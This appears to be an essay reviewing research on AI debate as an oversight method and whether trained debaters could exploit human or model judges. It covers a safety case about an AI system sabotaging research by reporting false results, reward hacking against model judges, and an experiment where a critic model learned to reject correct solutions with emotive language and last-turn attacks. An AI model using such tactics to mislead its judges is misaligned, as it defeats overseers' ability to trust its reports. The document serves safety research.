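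In the example with 100 steps, an estimator who knows only that one is wrong can give each a 99% chance of being right. Suppose, as a simplification of the real scoring, that the prover may challenge any figure as too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. A prover who picks a step at random gains nothing on average, because

99 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.99 = 0

Not knowing where the mistake lies now puts the prover at a disadvantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

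However, an estimator can also defeat some sound arguments by doubting every step a little. One hundred doubts of 1% each may add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer might support a claim that some code works with many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them matters little. If every practical argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error.

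An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version is dated July 2026. The mistake shows that experts can miss a flaw in a long argument even when nobody is trying to hide it.

The proof models human judgment as an oracle, a device that answers any question, and takes its answers as given. If a debater words a question so that people answer it wrongly, the wrong answer counts as correct in the proof. The protocol therefore addresses mistakes that are hard to locate, but does not stop a debater from manipulating the judge.

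Debate may also work less well in training than in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested it with language models trained by reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but their study is about the misaligned incentives that can arise in debate games.

### Judge error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs four claims to hold:

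- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

The last claim allows for occasional mistakes, including those that training on wrong verdicts might cause. Exploits cast doubt on the claim that success implies honesty, because a system that had learned a reliable way to mislead judges would also do well in debates. Its errors might not be occasional either, since it could use the same method whenever lying helped it win.

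The sketch presents these claims as ones that further research would have to establish. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), none of the alignment safety cases it lists, including this one, has been formally peer-reviewed.

### Experiments with human judges

Many experiments on debate have used questions about long stories that the debaters can read and the judge can't. Early debates with only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people, in which debaters could quote the story and judges could question them between turns. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

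The honest debaters sometimes lost because they made mistakes, such as misreading the story. More skilled debaters should make fewer mistakes, but skill would also help the dishonest side. Neither side had trained on the verdicts of thousands of judges, so the experiment is weak evidence about what an optimizer might find.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% without them. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping those that another model found most convincing. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as the designers of debate had hoped. But the researchers only chose among and revised a few arguments, guided by a model's preferences instead of human verdicts.

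Salman Rahman and colleagues tested the worry about existing beliefs more directly in 2025. They asked people with mainstream or more sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after consulting one, by up to about ten percentage points. The improvement was larger for people with mainstream views, but the sceptics also moved towards the truth. Adding an opponent therefore helped despite the judges' biases, at least when the debaters had not been trained to exploit them.

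### Debaters trained against model judges

Researchers who train debaters usually use another language model as the judge, because training needs far more verdicts than people can easily supply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a model judge became more accurate when the debaters had trained by competing against copies of themselves. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judge accuracy.

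*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on Google DeepMind's alignment blog, compares training a single model to satisfy a model judge with training through debate, using mathematics problems with known answers. With the single model, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, as one would expect if the model had learned to exploit the judge. Training through debate reduced the problem.

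The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge's ability, as Irving and Askell predicted. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single model on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of capability.

The opposing debater can also learn to exploit the judge. In another experiment from 2026, one model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, a second criticised them, and a small model judged the result. Training rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic often began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in its final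 statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer's solutions still improved during training, perhaps because a correct one remained its best chance of winning. The results came from a single training run for each version of the game, and a stronger judge resisted the attacks for longer. Emotive language and the advantage of speaking last are familiar from human debates, and Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that the order of turns might favour one side. But the researchers had to read the transcripts to discover how the critic combined the two. They could recognise the attacks as unfair because they had the correct answers to compare with the judge's verdicts.

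## Does the evidence from images carry over to arguments?

The image experiments showed that a search against neural networks can find images that also sway people, even though those people took no part in the search. Debaters trained against a model that predicts human verdicts would run a similar search over arguments. Whether this search would work as well depends partly on which properties of images made the first one succeed.

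### The ten cases side by side

A method counts as foreseen in the table's last column if someone trying to protect the judge could have learned of it beforehand.

| Case | Object of the search | Guide model | Tries | Judge's time | Opponent | Effect | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from ordinary networks | Pixel changes | Ten classifiers | Gradient steps, none on people | 63 milliseconds | No | 4 to 9 points more errors | Attack known, effect on people doubted |
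| Images from adversarially trained networks (Gaziv and colleagues) | Pixel changes | One classifier | Gradient steps, none on people | 200 milliseconds | No | 60% chose the target (chance 11%) | Not at this strength |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Drawings | None | Unrecorded | Unlimited | Explanation available | Equal lines still look unequal | Since 1889 |
| Two-option reward game | Timing of rewards | Network fitted to 484 players | Hundreds of thousands of training steps | 100 choices | No | 70% of choices on target (50% if even) | Tactics recognisable afterwards |
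| Random "profound" sentences | None, random words | None | One per sentence | A moment's thought | No | Rated 2.6 out of 5 | Yes |
| Riffle force | Ways of handling cards | None, real spectators | Unrecorded | Half a second | No | 98% took the card | By magicians |
| Fight store | Stories and staging | None, real victims | Unrecorded | Days | No | Success rate unknown | By con men and police |
| Model trained on approval | Answers | Reward model | One training run | 3 minutes | No | Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% | In outline |
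| AI against expert persuaders | Instructions to the model | None, tests on people | Eight sets of instructions | 14 minutes | No | Opinions moved 13 points | Yes |
| Physics debates | Arguments | None | Half a year of trials | 10 minutes to an hour | Yes | Judges unreliable | Evasion yes, obfuscated arguments no |

The effects have no common scale, so we can't use the table to rank the methods. A spectator loses nothing by taking the one clearly visible card, whereas evaluators in the approval experiment lost part of their pay when they accepted a wrong answer.

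No case in the table combines a trained optimizer, an opponent who answers it and a human judge. In most of the machine searches, the judges had milliseconds or minutes to respond. Con men gave their victims days, but nobody knows how often the cons failed. Researchers have trained AI debaters against each other, but used other models as judges. So any claim about what trained debaters would do to people has to be inferred from cases that differ in some important way.

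### Why errors lie close to most images

The mathematical case for expecting hidden errors comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start from Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. Suppose that the changes have a typical size *s*, and that a classifier gets a fraction *m* of the noisy versions of an image wrong, where *m* is less than one half. A theorem from 1975 then implies that at least half of the noisy versions lie within a distance of

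−*s* × (inverse normal of *m*)

of an image that the classifier gets wrong. The inverse normal of *m* is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction *m* of the curve below it. For 1%, that point is −2.33. Distance here means the total size of a change, measured in the same way as the budget of 30 in the 2023 image experiments.

For an image with 150,528 values, noise of size 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is

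−0.1 × (−2.33) ≈ 0.23

while the noise itself has a typical length of

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39

The classifier is still correct after 99% of random changes of length 39, but for most of the resulting inputs, a change less than a hundredth as long causes an error if its direction is chosen well.

A classifier that adds up weighted pixel values shows how this can happen. Its answer depends on only one direction of change, the one that raises the wrong score fastest. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions and moves the image only about 0.1 in that one. If 1% of the noisy images are still misclassified, the boundary must be 2.33 times that far away, or 0.23. With only three pixel values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, so it would usually be too small to reach even the nearest error. The surprising gap between random and aimed changes appears only when there are many values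 to change.

The theorem holds for any classifier, so it doesn't depend on the claim that deep networks are nearly linear, which failed a direct test. The errors could form a region of any shape, and regions without a flat boundary would be even closer to the typical noisy image. The theorem doesn't cover the distance from the original, noise-free image to the nearest error, but Ford and colleagues measured it and found it close to the distance expected for a linear classifier. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The noise had a typical length of 31.4, and a targeted search found an image labelled "poodle" only 0.19 from the original.

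People seem very different. If they misjudged 1% of pictures with random noise of length 30, then by the same formula half of those noisy pictures would be within about 0.18 of one they misjudged. The perturbations that changed most people's answers in 2023 were more than 100 times as large. One explanation is that people's rare mistakes on noisy pictures are lapses, such as a blink or a slip of the finger, which don't form the fixed set of misjudged inputs that the theorem requires. Another is that much smaller perturbations would work but no available guide model can find them. The theorem shows that nearby errors exist but doesn't provide a way to find them.

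### What changes when the input is an argument

A perturbation of length 0.23 changes a typical pixel value by 0.0006. Words can't change by such small amounts, so the theorem as it stands doesn't apply to text.

A similar theorem covers sets of two-way choices, so that obstacle is smaller than it looks. If every word in a 1,000-word argument has one exact synonym, and 1% of the possible versions fool a particular judge, then at least half of all versions are within about 37 swaps of one that fools the judge. Two versions picked at random differ in about 500 places. The aimed change is therefore smaller than the random one by a factor of about 13 rather than nearly 170, which is still a large difference.

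The synonyms are the unrealistic part, because in real prose the choice of one word limits the choice of the next, and few swaps leave the meaning unchanged. There is also no agreed way to measure how different two arguments are. Adding the word "not" can make a sound argument unsound, while a translation changes every word and may leave the argument intact. Ford and colleagues could assume that noise didn't change a picture's correct label, but nobody can assume that random changes to an argument leave its correct label unchanged.

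The theorem is also about how close errors are to a given input, which matters when an attacker has to stay near a particular image. A debater writes from scratch and can use any argument the rules allow, so what matters instead is how persuasive its best candidate argument is and whether it can recognise that candidate.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose the persuasiveness of possible arguments for a false answer follows a bell curve. The best of 10 random candidates is then about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. This kind of search requires only a way to produce candidates and a way to score them, not a measure of the distance between arguments.

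The main weakness is that a guide model's scores may not match the real effect on people. If the two have a correlation of *r*, the average gain shrinks to *r* times the figures above. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers. It assumes that the average argument for the false answer convinces 30% of judges, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between arguments.

| Candidates | Judges convinced, perfect scores | Judges convinced, *r* = 0.4 |
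|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 54% | 40% |

In this example, choosing from a million arguments with a poor model of judges works about as well as choosing from ten with a perfect model, so an attacker would gain more from a better model than from a faster computer. How much the arguments vary in persuasiveness matters just as much. If all the arguments a system can write are about equally persuasive, choosing among them helps little, as may have happened with the commercial models in the political experiments.

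Training is more powerful than a single round of selection because each round can start from the previous winner. The best of 100 candidates averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If an optimizer splits the 100 candidates into 10 rounds, picking the best of 10 each time and writing the next 10 as variations on it with the same spread, it could end up about 15 standard deviations above where it began. No real process would keep improving at that rate, since the variations eventually stop helping, but breeders, magicians and reinforcement learning all use repeated selection to get results that one large sample would almost never contain.

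Errors in the guide model accumulate in the same way. Reznik and colleagues made their divisive images without gradients, using only the networks' scores. Each run of their search produced up to 11,000 candidates, in 500 generations of 22. The networks' labels for these images matched people's choices only about half the time. This search was designed to find disagreement, but any search that goes far from the guide's training data risks a milder version of the same failure.

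Selection can affect people even when the material is ordinary. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein mentions sometimes scrolling through Twitter for two hours, although its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. This is an everyday case of scoring and selecting, but it concerns attention, not belief. He fears what a system could do if it generated video, sound and text for one person's brain as that person watched. That prediction assumes a guide model of one person far better than any researchers have built.

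### Sentences chosen to excite the brain

The closest experiment with language measured brain activity instead of opinions. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, studied the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left half of the brain that respond when people read or listen. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the network's average response from the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. On sentences left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.38. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.56.

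They used this guide to score about 1.8 million existing sentences and kept the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people then read them in the scanner. The sentences predicted to produce a high response produced one 85.7% above that of ordinary sentences, and those predicted to produce a low response produced one 97.5% below. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, a more traditional design, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. These results support the direction of the effect well, at least for these few readers, but its size depends heavily on how one measures it.

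The sentences were innocuous. Those chosen to raise the response included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those chosen to lower it included "We were sitting on the couch". Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended mainly on how unexpected the words were and how well formed the sentence was, so a stronger response may just mean that a sentence takes more work to read. They did not test whether the sentences changed what readers believed.

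A side experiment that partly failed may be the more useful result for understanding adversarial arguments. The researchers edited random sentences by following the model's gradient, as attackers do with images, instead of choosing among real sentences. In two participants, the sentences edited to raise the response did so by 57%, but the ones edited to lower it didn't. Many of them read like lists of words, which the model had never seen during fitting. Selecting natural sentences could both raise and lower the response, while gradient editing only raised it, though two participants are too few to settle the matter.

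This experiment is still a standard example of such control. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites it and adds that "the language network is not the whole mind." The review also notes that larger language models' word-by-word predictions fit human reading times less well, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at predicting how readers respond. A debater would need to predict what people conclude from an argument, which is several steps beyond predicting how hard their brains work to read it.

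### Judges as systems with security holes

In 2016, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, expected any version of human judgment to behave surprisingly badly on many inputs, because of trickery, threats or even bugs in the software that collects the judgments. A system optimized hard for human approval would probably end up producing such inputs. A model trained to imitate human judges would have their weaknesses as well as its own.

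Christiano preferred to measure security by how hard bad inputs are to find rather than by how common they are. He proposed "security amplification", which combines many copies of a judge into one that is harder to attack. Each round of amplification should multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. If each round made it ten times harder, six rounds would make it a million times harder.

One way to do this is to split an argument up so that no copy reads all of it. One copy might decide only whether a conclusion follows from two premises, without seeing the stirring prose around them. Christiano also suggested that an argument is "unreasonably compelling" if someone who fully understood how it had persuaded them would think it shouldn't have.

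Christiano himself gave some of the best replies to this worry. He considered people relatively secure by his measure, because other people can't reliably exploit them. He also found it very hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument that would keep passing his test, in which people must approve of how they were persuaded, of how they checked that, and so on. If an argument did pass, he was unsure whether to call it an exploit. But this reassurance applies to judges who carry out such checks, and the method he proposed for them is unproven. He later added that splitting up the input can't work on its own.

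Wei Dai, a computer engineer, drew the comparison with adversarial examples more directly in two short posts from December 2018, both now listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*. Dai suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small region of the inputs they might receive, and badly almost everywhere around it. Even an AI system trying to help could accidentally find moral or philosophical arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

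Dai also argued that attack is easier than defence. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the claim, so a machine can learn from every attempt. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to measure success at that. Cutting people off from outside messages would stop the manipulation but also keep them from learning.

Another AI safety researcher replied that the analogy was weaker than it seemed. Networks fail on images that barely differ from their training data, whereas human reasoning has coped with environments very unlike the ones people evolved in. The researcher added that slow, explicit thought should be able to notice when a quick reaction is wrong. Dai granted that the two check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want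 to believe. He doubted that the check would survive much stronger optimization than human manipulators can manage, and cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where even human manipulators had overcome it. But cults recruit from large populations, so, like mass-mailed frauds, they show that some people are vulnerable, not that a given judge is.

### Listeners who are hard to fool

The skeptical view starts from evolution. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Hugo Mercier (2017) argued that reasonably well-adapted people could not be strongly gullible, because accepting whatever others say would have hurt them too often. Communication that mostly harmed listeners would have died out, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Instead, people are vigilant. They compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate the arguments.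 In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier argued that people are on the whole too hard to influence, not too easy.

Several of the ten cases fit this view. People who knew the relevant field resisted irrelevant neuroscience and equations. The AI persuaders did best when told to supply facts, as one would expect if their audience responds to evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives the same grounds for doubting that a model could mislead people on a large scale: people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. The models still persuaded participants, but they did so partly with invented evidence. The participants may therefore have been vigilant about the quality of the arguments but unable to check the facts.

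Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. A more specific objection is that vigilance relies on signals that may be unreliable when they come from a language model. Among people, a clear and well-organised explanation usually takes some knowledge to produce, but a language model can write one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesises that the training that makes such systems useful may also give them traits that get past people's vigilance, even without any inaccuracy or intent to deceive.

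Debate weakens two of Mercier's three checks. Judges can't rely much on what they already believe, because debate is for questions they couldn't answer alone. If both debaters are copies of one model and both are trying to win, their competence and motives give the judge no reason to trust one over the other. Debate strengthens the third check, evaluating the arguments, because each debater gains by pointing out flaws in the other's case. But a debater can also invent flaws.

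Vigilance can lead to a wrong verdict, because a judge who distrusts surprising claims will tend to reject a surprising truth. A dishonest debater can therefore do well by defending a common misconception. So although Mercier's evidence makes it less likely that an argument could persuade an ordinary judge of absolutely anything, it is much weaker evidence on whether a debater could win 60% of close cases with the wrong answer.

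### What would count as unanticipated

Christiano, Dai and Mercier could all agree that people have weaknesses but disagree about whether a strong optimizer would discover new ones or only exploit the known ones better.

To settle that, researchers need a workable definition of "unanticipated". They could count an exploit as unanticipated if the checks that designers wrote down before training would not have caught it. This standard is more useful than accepting a warning that judges may be biased, which covers every possible exploit, or requiring designers to predict an argument word for word, which would make every exploit unanticipated.

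By this standard, most of the tactics in the ten cases were known ones used more effectively. Handbooks of rhetoric already describe confident errors, selective facts and floods of claims, and the AI's lead over expert debaters disappeared when its messages were as slow and short as theirs. Obfuscated arguments have a better claim to be new, because researchers discovered them by playing out debates, but they would also defeat a perfectly rational judge.

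The images with the smallest perturbations are the clearest precedent for a new kind of exploit. They shifted people's choices slightly toward the attacker's answer, while people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A similar argument would contain some phrase, order or rhythm that shifted verdicts, though neither judges nor designers could explain why.

An experiment could test whether arguments can mislead people through tactics nobody has identified. Researchers would first list every tactic they know and publish a check for each. They would then train debaters on human verdicts about questions with known answers, and measure how often new judges were right. Suppose that accuracy falls from 80% to 55% during training. Editors who don't know which side is right could rewrite the arguments to remove flattery, false confidence, excess length and everything else on the list. If accuracy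 recovers to 75%, the known tactics account for 20 of the 25 lost points, and the other 5 remain unexplained.

The other five points would only suggest a new exploit, because the editors might have missed traces of the old tactics. To prove that there is one, researchers would have to isolate the feature responsible, add it to fresh arguments for true and for false answers, and show that it shifts the verdicts of new judges in both cases. Asking the judges what persuaded them would not be enough, as the magic experiments showed. Researchers should also test whether the effect survives once an opponent points the feature out, because an exploit that stops working then is much less dangerous to debate.

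Training could make even known tactics strong enough to defeat the checks, because designers would probably have based those checks on how persuasive humans are. If a search found no new tactics, that result would also be hard to interpret. The search might have failed because the model guiding it was poor, as happened in the 2023 image searches that relied on an ordinary network.
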